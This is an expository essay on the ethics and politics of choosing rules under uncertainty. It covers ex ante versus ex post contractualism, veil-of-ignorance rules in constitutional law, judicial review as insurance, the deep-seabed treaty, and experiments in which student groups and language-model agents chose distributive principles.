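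On the distributive view, Nadia may ask for another draw because it would again make everyone's prospects equal, and the next loser may do the same. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* reports a reply from the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who would measure expectations at only one relevant time, so that one toss is enough. Step 4 needs this assumption, but Nadia can still ask why the relevant time is before the draw. An equal chance of each position treats people equally beforehand but gives "no guarantee against extreme inequality" afterwards (*What is the general Welfare?*, 2025).

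### Deciding as if one knew the result

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve try to show that it is irrational to judge cases like R from the earlier moment. They imagine two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has two medicines and must give both boys the same one. The first leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8. The second leaves one boy with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, with equal chances for each boy. The second medicine gives each boy an expected value of 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favours it.

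They then ask what Teresa would do if she knew who would be unlucky. They assume that she is rightly willing to give up some total wellbeing to help the worse off, so she would choose the first medicine whether she knew it was Bill or Adam. They take it as a basic principle of rationality that if she knows she would make the same choice with full information, whatever that information turned out to be, she should make that choice now. The same reasoning applies to R. There are ten possible losers, and anyone who would reject R on learning the loser's name, whatever the name, should reject it before the draw.

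A utilitarian can reject this argument, because he would choose R even if he knew that Nadia would lose. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that it is wrong to sacrifice a known person in this way, and argue that it is just as wrong when we don't know who that person will be.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also question how much the approval of ignorant people can justify. If Teresa knew that Bill would do badly and his guardian did not, she could not defend the second medicine to Bill by pointing to his guardian's approval. The same is true if neither of them knew but she could easily have found out. They conclude that she should ask what fully informed guardians would say, and she can work out that they would disagree. This conclusion is less secure than the judgments about the two cases, because in both somebody knew or could have learned the truth. In the case of the ten voters, nobody can know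 before the draw who will lose.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made their patients children so that respect for the patients' choices would not affect the argument. For adults, they give two reasons to think that Teresa may still choose the first medicine. First, the adults' wishes rest on incomplete information. Second, respect for autonomy requires her to defer to people only on choices they have a right to make, and the medicine is hers. The second reason does not apply if R and S divide something that the ten voters own together. The argument is therefore stronger against a benefactor who gambles with other people's prospects than against people who gamble with their own.

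In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have prevented some early deaths. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting as a woman's agent should not advise her against her expected interest. But they think officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, so a small expected benefit to each woman from forgoing screening does not settle what officials should do. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would consider moving money from services that help every woman a little to making the test less burdensome, even if this slightly lowered every woman's prospects.

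The principle of full information does not always favour the equal option. If the distributive view of lotteries is right, a full description of each result includes the fact that the loser had a fair chance. Teresa must then ask whether it is better for both boys to be considerably impaired than for one to have perfect sight and the other to be severely impaired after having had an even chance of a cure. If she thinks not, she should choose the gamble, and the principle supports that choice.

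### Complaints before the draw and after it

The same dispute divides the followers of T. M. Scanlon, whose *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) develops a contract theory without a veil. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that people's reasons for rejecting a principle count one by one and cannot be added together. So on this view it is wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has as strong a complaint as the person killed.

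The theory favours R if we compare complaints before the draw and S if we compare them after. Before the draw, each voter's expected wellbeing is 10 lower under S, and nobody has a complaint against R. After the draw, Nadia's complaint against R is 80, and the strongest complaint against S is 20. Scanlon's original version compares complaints after the event, which philosophers call ex post contractualism. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), defends the ex ante version, which compares them beforehand.

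The case for the ex ante version starts from everyday risks. Endörfer borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, in which parts occasionally fall off aeroplanes and badly injure people on the ground. Somebody will almost certainly be injured this way, and that person's complaint is stronger than any single traveller's complaint about not flying. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to forbid air travel. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that contractualist limits on adding up complaints would rule out all action if applied to such risks. The philosopher Aaron James describes a dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Ex post complaints make the risks of most public policy hard to justify, but ex ante complaints may turn the theory into cost-benefit analysis. He prefers the ex ante version and requires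 that a policy both benefit everyone in expectation and leave nobody with a reasonable complaint about the risk itself.

Frick supports his view by splitting a mass vaccination into individual gambles. The same argument works for R if each person's risk is separate. Suppose ten doctors each offer one patient a nine in ten chance of 100 and a one in ten chance of 0 instead of a certain 80. Each patient has good reason to accept, and her choice affects nobody else. It would be odd if these treatments became wrong because a single doctor gave all ten. This is also a difficulty for Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, since they don't object to such a gamble when only one person's interests are at stake.

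One problem with ex ante contractualism is that whether a rule is permissible can depend on who knows what. If the voters know that Nadia will lose, she has a complaint of 80 and R is wrong, but if her name is in a sealed envelope, R is permissible, even though she loses the same amount. An official who wanted to adopt R would therefore have a reason to leave the envelope closed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views give moral importance to irrelevant information about identity. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what people know. Once someone has drawn the lot, Nadia's objective chance of losing is no longer one in ten, whether or not anyone opens the envelope. Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, thinks the implications of the ex ante view are bad enough that contractualists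 should adopt the ex post view.

The envelope also raises a doubt about ex ante Pareto. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that someone can believe something about the morning star without believing it about the evening star, although they are the same planet. Similarly, before the draw, "Nadia" can expect 90 from R, but "whoever draws the 0" can expect nothing, although they are the same person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incomplete until we say which descriptions count. On one reading, R need only be better for everyone under some way of picking people out, but the paper argues that this amounts to a version of utilitarianism. The more promising reading requires R to be better under every allowable description. If "whoever draws the 0" is allowable, R fails that test, and ex ante Pareto does not recommend it.

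Suikkanen offers a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Endörfer asks what the winners owe the losers. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses his left arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each faces a one in a million risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be injured. If $1 million would compensate for losing an arm, the ex ante burden on each person is worth $1. Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can explain why we owe everyone $1, but not why we owe Jeb $1 million, which he calls the callousness objection.

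A defender might reply that people under the flight paths would rather have insurance worth $1 million to the injured than $1 each in cash. This is probably true of money, but it doesn't help with R. If the nine winners could each transfer 10 units of wellbeing to Nadia, all ten would end at 90, which is better than S for everybody. Yet on the ex ante view nobody has a reason to insist on the transfer, because a certain 90 is as good as the gamble. On the ex post view, Nadia has a very strong claim to it. Where such a transfer is possible, she can accept R and object only that the others kept all their winnings.

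### Who loses together

The discussion so far concerns a rule under which exactly one of the ten voters must lose. Each voter would have the same prospects if the ten ran separate risks or all shared one, but the chance that somebody loses would be very different, and so would the implications of the competing views.

| Version of R | Chance that somebody loses | Ex ante contractualism | Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Ex post contractualism |
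|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten loses by lot | 100% | R | S | S |
| Each has a separate one in ten chance of losing | 65% | R | No verdict | S, if the loss counts as foreseeable |
| All ten lose together, with a chance of one in ten | 10% | R | No objection to R | Probably R |

The verdicts attributed to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume the prophylactic view of lotteries. When all ten share one risk, nobody gains at another's expense. Teresa would want R if she knew things would go well and S if she knew they would not, so what she would want with full information does not settle the choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve still accept ex ante Pareto in such cases. If a community agrees to build on a flood plain and loses everything, the choice may have been unwise, but no member can say that the others gained from her loss.

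The case is harder when each person's risk is separate. Teresa would prefer R if nobody lost, which has a 35 per cent chance of happening, so the principle of full information does not settle the choice. With 1,000 people instead of ten, the chance that nobody loses is less than one in a billion, but not zero. An egalitarian who wants to reject R there still needs a further principle for weighing the possible results by their probability. Marta's country is in this position, because each accident is a separate event, though with about 100 injuries a year somebody is almost certain to be hurt.

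Endörfer's test for a foreseeable harm also becomes unclear. He first says that a harm is foreseeable when each of *n* people runs a risk of about 1/*n*, and then that this means somebody will almost certainly suffer it. All three versions of R pass the first test, but only the lot clearly passes the second. The second test fits the ex post view better, since that view depends on our knowing that there will be a victim. He allows that even an ex post contractualist might discount the harm by its probability if there may well be no victim.

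If the ten people apply R ten times, drawing lots afresh each time, and a loss in one round does not affect the next, each can expect a total of 900, against 800 under S. A given person does worse than under S only by losing three or more times, which has a probability of about 7 per cent. Over fifty rounds, the probability of doing worse falls below 1 per cent. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's hope that a rule covering many small decisions will leave few people with a grievance, but repetition does not help someone whose first loss is death or blindness.

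### Bad luck and bad judgement

Nadia may regret the draw without thinking she was wrong to vote for R. If she would choose R again knowing only the odds, she was unlucky. Her position is different if the voters were wrong about the odds. R is better than S for each voter only if the chance of losing is below one in five. If it was really one in three, each voter could expect only 67, and voting for R was a mistake for the winners as well as for her.

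A bad result is not always evidence of a mistake. When a lot must pick one loser, the voters learn nothing about the odds from Nadia's loss, unless she suspects that somebody rigged the draw. When each person's risk is separate, the number of losers is informative. If the risk is really one in ten, five or more people out of ten will lose only about once in 600 trials. A shared risk is the hardest to judge afterwards, because a disaster that strikes all ten would happen one time in ten even if their estimate was right, and they may never get a second trial.

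Voters can also agree because each is mistaken in a different way. Suppose S offered 95 and each of the ten privately thought she had only a one in fifty chance of losing under R. Each would expect 98 and vote for R. But somebody is certain to lose, and the ten chances add up to only a fifth, so they cannot all be right. At the true odds, R is worth 90 and S would have been better for everyone. Mongin (2016) calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity" and argues that it has no normative standing. Economists are still trying to combine the judgements of people who hold different beliefs. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), Kurata and Nakamura tried a modified Pareto principle in 2025, found that it had the same problem as the original, and had to weaken it.

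The voters could also be wrong about the stakes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve measure utility by what a person would prefer after thinking calmly with all the relevant information. If nobody understood what life at 0 was like, the vote for R does not show that R was better for anybody in that sense.

A mistake does not automatically release people from a real promise. On Brennan and Buchanan's account, the others have relied on Nadia's word, and Dworkin would enforce a contract against someone who misjudged her own interests. But a vote based on a false estimate is poor evidence that the rule was good for her, and it binds her only as a promise. If a defender claims only that Nadia *would* have agreed, that claim fails once the estimate is corrected. Voters who distrust their estimates can decide in advance when to reopen a rule, as in some proposals for AI agreements.

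### What Nadia's vote can justify

On the ex ante views, Nadia's vote is useful evidence but not essential. R was better for each person beforehand, so her loss is justified, however large, provided that the odds and stakes were as the voters believed. Someone with the same prospects who was abroad on the day of the vote would have no stronger complaint. Ex ante contractualists would judge a rule that named Nadia as the loser differently, although Harsanyi's total would be the same.

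Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that the vote cannot make R the better result. The vote can still matter if the voters were risking only what was theirs to risk, or if whoever chose the rule was acting as their agent. A legislature that adopts R for a whole population cannot simply assume that either condition holds. It can defend losses from shared risks more easily than losses that a known number of people must bear for the others' benefit.

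An ex post contractualist can say the most on Nadia's behalf, but can still take her vote into account. Endörfer notes that, for Scanlon, a person's choice to run a risk typically affects what others owe her only to the extent that it could have changed her chance of harm. Under unanimity, Nadia could have stopped R by voting against it, so her complaint is weaker than that of Jeb, who had no say in whether aeroplanes flew over his farm. Under a majority rule, her single vote would probably have changed nothing. The severity of the 0 outcome also matters, because Rawls's idea of the strains of commitment suggests that there are some losses nobody can honestly promise to accept. If 0 means a year of lower pay, the nine can reasonably hold her to the vote, but if it means destitution while they live comfortably, they need a better answer than that she once had the same chance as they did.

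## Whether real rule-makers have been uncertain of their position

Nadia's ten voters did not know who would lose, because the draw came after the vote. People who write constitutions and treaties have no such arrangement, so whether they have been uncertain of their own positions is a historical question. If they usually knew who would gain, step 1 of the argument is false and Buchanan and Tullock's version fails. Rawls's and Harsanyi's versions would be unaffected, because they only ask people to imagine not knowing their positions.

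The Econlib post on Magna Carta contrasts Buchanan's view with the rival view that most constitutional rules are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". The American Senate fits the rival view well. Delaware's delegates knew in 1787 that theirs would be a small state. The Constitution gives each state two senators whatever its population, and forbids taking away a state's equal vote without its consent.

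### Rules that hide their winners

Designers can sometimes create uncertainty that would not otherwise arise. *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Adrian Vermeule, 2001) distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is to keep a person from knowing who she is, as in Rawls's thought experiment. The other is to let her know who she is but make it hard to tell whether people like her will gain. For example, a stock-market regulator who must put her savings in a blind trust knows that she is rich, but not which of her decisions would make her richer. Real constitutions mostly use the second way.

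Vermeule's examples mainly concern legislators and judges working under the US Constitution, not the people who wrote it, but they help to show how well deliberately created uncertainty works. A law has to be both general and prospective to keep legislators uncertain about whom it will punish. If a law against theft covers everybody and applies only to future thefts, legislators cannot easily tell whom it will punish. If it instead punished everyone who had stolen in the past, they would need to know only whether they or their friends had ever stolen. If it punished future thefts by people named Vermeule, everyone else could vote for it without worrying.

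Brennan and Buchanan expect the long life of constitutional rules to have much the same effect as not knowing one's future position, but Vermeule doubts this. Suppose a party can pass a rule that will bring it a gain of 10 in the present term. In each of the ten terms after that, it cannot tell whom the rule will favour, and it expects to lose 2 on average. Over the whole period, the rule leaves the party 10 worse off. But if the party cares half as much about each term as about the one before, it counts the later losses as only about 2 in total, and it votes for the rule.

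Delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 argued to each other that the rules would last long enough that no one could be sure how they would affect him or his descendants. George Mason, who wanted the people to elect the House of Representatives directly, said that the descendants of the rich would be spread through the lowest classes within a few years, so family feeling should make the rich provide for the poor. Gouverneur Morris asked how anyone could know which state he or his children would live in next year. Vermeule reports that these appeals largely failed. In many cases the delegates from large and small states pursued their short-term interests, and they had to settle the major choices partly by bargaining. The compromise on seats in Congress passed by five states to four, with the Massachusetts delegation split.

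People can also get round a durable rule. When the Supreme Court decided the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*, it wrote that its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances", so the justices in the majority did not have to worry about how later courts might use it. Others may also evade a rule later. The legal scholar Neal Katyal argued that Republicans impeaching a Democratic president in 1998 would have reason to read the impeachment clauses moderately, because Democrats might one day apply the same reading to a Republican. Vermeule answers that the Republicans could expect future Democrats to reinterpret the precedent anyway, so they would gain nothing by restraint.

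Delay works better because it removes the short-term gain. If the rule in the example could not take effect until the next term, the party would never receive the 10 and would vote against it. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who may lose her seat does not know whether she or her replacement would receive a pay rise. Delay does less to restrain a member with a safe seat, who can be fairly confident of receiving the rise herself.

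### What a veil costs

Vermeule asks why constitutions rarely use rules that keep lawmakers uncertain of their own position. Part of his answer is that such rules also deprive lawmakers of information. If every law took effect ten years after its passage, legislators would find it much harder to favour themselves, but citizens would always live under laws written without knowledge of the past decade.

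Vermeule gives more weight to a second drawback, the loss of what the framers called energy. The framers thought self-interest moved people to act far more than impartial reason did, so officials who cannot tell what they stand to gain will do less. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution restricts Congress with several veil rules and the president with hardly any. The framers feared busy legislatures, and they wanted a vigorous executive even if some of his projects served his own interests. Vermeule acknowledges that this is an interpretation of the text, not a finding about how presidents behave.

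The point about energy also makes step 1 harder to satisfy. Writing a constitution takes months of work, and people who have no idea how they will fare under it have less reason to volunteer than people who know what they want. So the people who take part may be those who are least uncertain of their position.

### Reading uncertainty from the text

Stefan Voigt's *Veilonomics* (2015) surveys theoretical, experimental and empirical work on both kinds of veil. He asks whether veils help to identify rules that a large group could accept unanimously, and whether thicker veils lead people to choose rules that redistribute more. He concludes that the central conjectures of this literature are unsatisfactory in theory and that experiments and other evidence have refuted them. He is criticizing the use of veils to explain and predict what people choose, so a Rawlsian who uses the veil only to work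 out what is fair could accept most of his argument.

Voigt's survey is a chapter of *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (Imbeau and Jacob 2015), a book that tries to measure how uncertain drafters were. The political scientists Imbeau and Jacob and their colleagues treat a constitution as a record of its drafters' motives. They assume that drafters agree most easily on matters where they cannot foresee their own positions. Drafters can usually expect to stay wealthy and well educated, but they may lose office. So the more uncertain they were, the more their text should deal with political authority rather than wealth or knowledge. It should also deal more with power over other people, and more with denying powers than with granting them.

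Two trained students divided the constitutions of 16 countries into "power relations", passages that give or deny somebody the capacity to do something. They found an average of about 565 per constitution and classified each one. In reliability tests, their agreement scored between 0.82 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Share of power relations that | Average | Highest | Lowest |
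|---|---|---|---|
| rest on political authority | 75% | United States, 85% | Switzerland, 62% |
| give power over other people | 47% | France, 55% | Switzerland, 37% |
| deny a power | 4% | United States | Cameroon and Canada |
| rest on authority and give power over other people | 36% | France, among others | Switzerland, 26% |

Only the first of the three expectations held. Slightly under half of the passages concerned power over other people, and very few denied anyone a power. Ingold and Varone's *Testing the "Veil of Ignorance" Hypothesis over Time* (2015) compared Swiss texts from 1874, 1999 and 2011 and likewise confirmed the first expectation and rejected the others.

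To check that the combined score in the last row measured uncertainty, Imbeau and Jacob compared it with each country's level of democracy and the age of its regime. More democratic countries should score higher, because their politicians have more reason to fear losing office. Scores should be lower under older regimes, since people who have lived together for a long time under one regime should be surer of their prospects. Both patterns appeared, and the two factors together accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in scores, but this is weak support because the comparison covered only 16 countries.

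A more serious problem is that the method involves inferring a motive from a text that has an obvious alternative explanation. Constitutions exist to distribute political authority, so a drafter who knew where he would end up would also write mostly about authority. Cameroon scores above average both on authority and on power over other people, which should mean that its drafters were uncertain. Yet the book's chapter on Chad and Cameroon reports that the two presidents controlled the drafting and were fairly confident of the outcome. The chapter on Germany notes that the American, British and French occupiers intervened regularly while the Germans wrote their Basic Law, so the text may reflect bargaining between them as much as anyone's uncertainty.

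The economist Roger Congleton, endorsing the book, writes that its contributors generally found considerable uncertainty in constitutional negotiations. This is compatible with Voigt's conclusion, because drafters may be quite unsure of their future and still write rules that look nothing like what the theory predicts.

### When a vote costs nothing

Even if a veil hid people's positions completely, they might not choose prudently. Some economists think many votes are expressive. Since one vote in a large electorate almost never changes the result, people may vote to show what they approve of, much as a fan cheers for a team.

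Marta's country shows how a veil encourages people to vote to express their feelings. Suppose each of the 100,000 voters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of casting the deciding vote. If Marta knew that a careful driver would injure her, the strict rule would be worth $50,000 to her and her vote for it would be worth $50. Because she does not know, the choice between the rules is worth only $10 a year to her, and her vote is worth one cent a year. If she feels that anyone who injures a pedestrian ought to pay, she can express that feeling by voting for the strict rule at almost no cost. If most voters do the same, they end up on average $10 a year worse off than under the fault rule.

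*Expressive and Instrumental Voting* develops this into an objection to Buchanan's whole approach. It argues that veils like his induce expressive voting at the constitutional stage, which removes the moral benefits he ascribes to unanimity. Buchanan treats a person's vote as evidence of how a rule affects her, and an expressive vote is poor evidence of that. A defender could reply that Marta's feeling about drivers is an impartial moral view and no worse than prudence. But then voters will agree only if they share moral views, whereas uncertainty was supposed to produce agreement among people who did not. The objection is theoretical, and its force depends on how many people really vote this way.

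A small group of drafters avoids the problem because each vote can affect the outcome, but its members can often foresee that they will hold power under the new rules. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* concludes that they would set themselves up as oligarchs. Some remedies do not depend on a veil. In 1791 the members of the French Constituent Assembly, on Robespierre's suggestion, made themselves ineligible for the first legislature under the constitution they were writing. Vermeule classes this as a conflict-of-interest rule because it ensured that the drafters knew they would not sit in that legislature. A veil rule would have left them unsure, for instance by filling the seats by lot.

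### Courts as insurance against losing power

Politicians in a competitive democracy are often unsure whether they will win the next election. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), argues that this uncertainty explains why governments create courts that can strike down their own laws. Under what he calls the insurance theory, a party that may soon be in opposition accepts limits on itself to gain protection from its successors.

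Suppose a governing party values holding office at 10 without a constitutional court, and values being in opposition at −15, because its rivals could then do as they liked. With a court, these values are 6 and −5. If the party has an even chance of winning, it can expect −2.5 without the court and 0.5 with it. It will prefer the court unless it thinks its chance of winning is above about 71 per cent. But once it has won, it would do better without the court.

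Ginsburg's cases fit this reasoning. In 1987, when several leaders had a serious chance of becoming president, South Korea's government and opposition negotiated a constitution with a strong constitutional court that individuals can petition directly. The ruling party's candidate, Roh Tae-woo, won that December with less than 37 per cent of the vote. In Mongolia, the former communist party expected to keep winning elections, and the 1992 constitution lets parliament reject the constitutional court's first ruling, after which the full court must decide again. The party won 70 of the 76 seats in parliament that year.

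South Korea also shows that such insurance may give its holder little protection. In 1996 Roh, by then out of office, faced prosecution for his part in the military's seizure of power in 1979 and 1980. A special law had reopened such cases. Five of the constitutional court's nine judges objected to part of the law, but striking it down required six. The criminal courts convicted Roh.

Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg tested the theory on a larger scale in *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. The share of constitutions that let courts set aside legislation rose from 38 per cent in 1951 to 83 per cent in 2011. They measured political competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties, and found that countries were more likely to adopt constitutional review when the gap was small. They found no general evidence for rival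 explanations such as federalism or the spread of the idea between countries. This is better evidence for step 1 than the content analysis of constitutions, because they measured competition separately from the texts they wanted to explain.

Their study covers what constitutions provide, but politicians may treat courts differently in practice. Matthew Stephenson's 2003 formal model suggests that parties will keep respecting an independent court only if elections are competitive enough, the court's rulings are moderate, and the parties care enough about the future and about avoiding risk. In a 2010 comparison of Russia and Ukraine, Maria Popova found that judges in Ukraine, where politics was more competitive, were less independent in disputes over the registration of election candidates. A government that fears losing the next election has a strong motive to pressure judges now, so uncertainty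 can lead politicians both to create a court and to interfere with it.

The insurance theory supports only part of step 1. Parties that alternate in power will want protection for whichever is in opposition. But a small party that expects never to govern has nothing to offer the others in return for protection, and neither does the permanent minority in Buchanan and Tullock's village. Such a group may benefit from a court that others created to protect themselves, but only if those others needed protection from the same abuses.

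### The deep seabed

In the 1960s, governments began to discuss who should own the minerals on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. The main attraction was manganese nodules, lumps of rock that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted a declaration to that effect in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. At the time, nobody had mined the nodules commercially or knew what they would be worth.

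But governments were never fully uncertain of their position. They knew that only a few countries had companies that might be able to mine at such depths, and that some others exported the same metals from mines on land. A year before the declaration, a resolution against exploiting the seabed until governments had agreed on an international regime passed by only 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. States could all support the principle of common heritage partly because it did not yet settle who would pay or who would mine.

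The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 set up an International Seabed Authority, which would license seabed mining, and an international mining company, the Enterprise, which member states would help to finance. Private firms had to be ready to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and limits on production protected countries with mines on land. The Convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the United States, Britain and West Germany all declined to sign. Congress had already passed an act in 1980 allowing American companies to apply for licences from their own government.

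One clause used real uncertainty rather well. A firm applying for a mining site had to propose an area big enough for two operations and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose which half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Because the firm did not know which half it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly, even though it knew who it was.

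By late 1993, 60 states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Almost all of them were developing countries, so the Authority would have begun work without most of the states that could pay for it or mine under it. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules but kept the clause on dividing sites. It removed the production limits, the duty to sell technology, and the requirement that states finance a mine for the Enterprise. It also dropped a procedure under which three quarters of the members could eventually have imposed amendments on the rest.

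The 1994 agreement also guarantees a seat on the Authority's council to the state that had the largest economy on the day the Convention came into force. Only the United States fits that description. By Vermeule's standard, the guarantee is the reverse of a veil rule, since everyone who voted for it knew which country would benefit.

Other things had changed besides knowledge of who stood to gain. Metal prices had fallen, mining looked further off than it had in the 1970s, and fewer governments believed in central planning. Still, the new terms favoured the countries whose refusal could do the most damage. This resembles Buchanan's renegotiation test, in which people know their advantages and bargain with them, more than his veil of uncertainty. The concessions were meant chiefly for the United States, which has still not ratified the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials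 to speed up licences under the 1980 act. The Authority's secretary-general maintains that no state may mine the deep seabed outside the Convention, while the United States replies, in effect, that it refused to join.

### Interests and theories

The seabed negotiators disagreed about their countries' shares, and also about whether an international company could run mines competently for everyone's benefit or would waste the resource. They would still have disagreed about the company if none of them had known whether their own country was rich.

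In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Viktor Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) separate two things that economists usually combine under the word "preferences". A person's constitutional interests are the results she would like rules to produce. Her constitutional theories are her beliefs about what results particular rules would produce. In their view, the social contract idea of political agreement deals mainly with interests, the idea of politics as a dialogue deals mainly with theories, and the two ideas are complementary.

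Buchanan and Tullock had already distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of opinion. The later paper makes it easier to see that a veil can at best align interests. The members of a convention might all fear losing the next election and want protection against abuse by the winners, but their vote could still split three ways. One thinks a constitutional court would protect them, another expects the winners to pack the court and prefers a second chamber, and a third would rather divide power among the regions. A fourth might agree that a court would work but oppose it because she thinks unelected judges have no right to overrule a parliament. Her objection rests on neither her interests nor a prediction, so more uncertainty about her own future would not change her mind.

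These differences also matter to those who lose later. If the convention creates a court that the winners then pack, and the second member suffers under its rulings, he can say that he predicted this. The others therefore cannot answer that he objects only because the rule went against him.

Much of the evidence that could settle a disagreement over theories comes from using a rule, and by then people have also learned whom it favours. In 1994 governments knew much more about the economics of mining nodules than they had in 1970, and had a much better idea of whose companies would do it.

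## Experiments on choosing rules and then keeping them

An experimenter can create a small-scale version of the Convention of 1787 in which the delegates don't know which state they come from. She tells a group that some members will do better than others, lets them agree on a rule, and only then assigns the positions. This tests whether people who don't know their position choose alike, as steps 2 and 3 of the argument predict, and whether they keep to the rule once they know what they lose by it.

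### What groups choose

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind and described it in *Choosing Justice* (1992). *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) summarises the design and then repeats it with AI agents. Thirty-four groups of five students from the United States, Canada and Poland considered four principles for choosing between income distributions. One principle selects the distribution whose lowest income is highest, which is maximin applied to income. Another selects the distribution with the highest average income. The other two also maximise the average, but one guarantees everybody a minimum income and the other limits the gap between rich and poor.

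Each student first practised alone. She chose a principle, drew one of five income classes at random, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's income. Each group of five then talked for at least five minutes and had to agree unanimously on a principle, for higher stakes and without seeing the distributions that would set their pay. If they failed to agree, a random draw settled it.

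| Principle | Student groups | Groups of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Highest lowest income | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 33 |

One student group chose maximin, which Rawls compares with his principles, and one chose the average, which Harsanyi defends. In the earlier example, rule A has an average income of 56 and a lowest income of 8, rule B has 40 and 30, and rule C has 55 and 25. Under the popular compromise, a group that insists on a minimum of 20 discards rule A and chooses rule C, which lowers the average by only 1. If it insists on 28, it has to choose rule B. The compromise therefore leaves much of the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi open until somebody sets the minimum.

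A fifth of the groups reached no agreement, although each had only five student members and four options to consider. Uncertainty made people's choices more similar, but not similar enough for the unanimity that step 3 requires. The design also did not test compliance, because the experimenters paid people according to the group's decision. Nobody who landed in a high class could keep more than the principle allowed.

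Deck and colleagues replaced the students with groups of language-model agents, which took turns to speak and played for symbolic payoffs. The AI groups favoured the same principle more strongly than the students did, but the results depended on the model and language used. With models from Chinese developers, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. Groups working in Spanish failed to agree in 15 of 34 cases, compared with 4 for groups working in English. Anyone using such simulations to find out what people would have agreed to would have to justify the choice of model and language.

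### Keeping the rule once positions are known

Sacconi and Faillo (2010), in *Conformity, reciprocity and the sense of justice*, used what they call the exclusion game to study compliance with an agreed rule. Two players each take 3, 4 or 6 of 12 units, and a third player, who has no say, gets whatever is left. Students at the University of Trento first played without any agreement. Later they voted unanimously on a rule of division behind a veil of ignorance and played again, free to break the rule. Most kept it, and play was less selfish than before the vote.

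They explain this with a formula in which a player's satisfaction is her money plus λ times a conformity score between 0 and 1. Here λ measures how much she cares about keeping a fair agreement, and the score depends on what she does and what she expects the other player to do. In one example, the players have agreed on 4 each. If she expects the other to ask for 4, keeping the rule gives her 4 + λ and asking for 6 gives her 6, so she keeps it if λ is greater than 2. If she expects the other to ask for 6, the score is zero. Keeping the rule then gives her only 4, however much she cares about agreements, so she asks for 6 too.

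The model predicts that an agreement works by changing what people expect of each other. *The social contract in the laboratory* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) tested this with 332 students in Milan and Trento. Groups of four divided 60 tokens worth €0.50 each. Three active players each asked for 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth received the rest. If all three asked for 15, everyone got €7.50. If all three asked for 20, they got €10 each and the fourth got nothing.

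Some groups played the game without voting on a rule. The other 69 first voted on one without knowing who would be the powerless fourth player, and all of them reached unanimity within the ten rounds allowed. Sixty-three chose the equal split, four left the fourth player 6 tokens, and two left him none. The unanimity is weak evidence that the students meant to follow the rule, because the vote bound nobody and a group that failed to agree received only a €3 attendance fee. Even a student who planned to take 20 tokens therefore had reason to vote for the equal split.

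The vote nevertheless changed what people did. Among players who had made no agreement, about 74 per cent asked for the maximum and fewer than 5 per cent for 15. Where the same four people had voted together, 37 per cent asked for the maximum and 46 per cent for 15. About half of the active players kept the rule their group had chosen.

In two further versions, the experimenters moved one active player from each group into another group after the vote. In the first version, only the newcomer learned what her new group had chosen. In the second, the existing members also learned what the newcomer's old group had chosen, which was nearly always the same equal split. Compliance was 39 per cent in the first version and 44 per cent in the second. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people keep a rule because they took part together in agreeing on it, and that having accepted an identical rule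 in another group is not enough.

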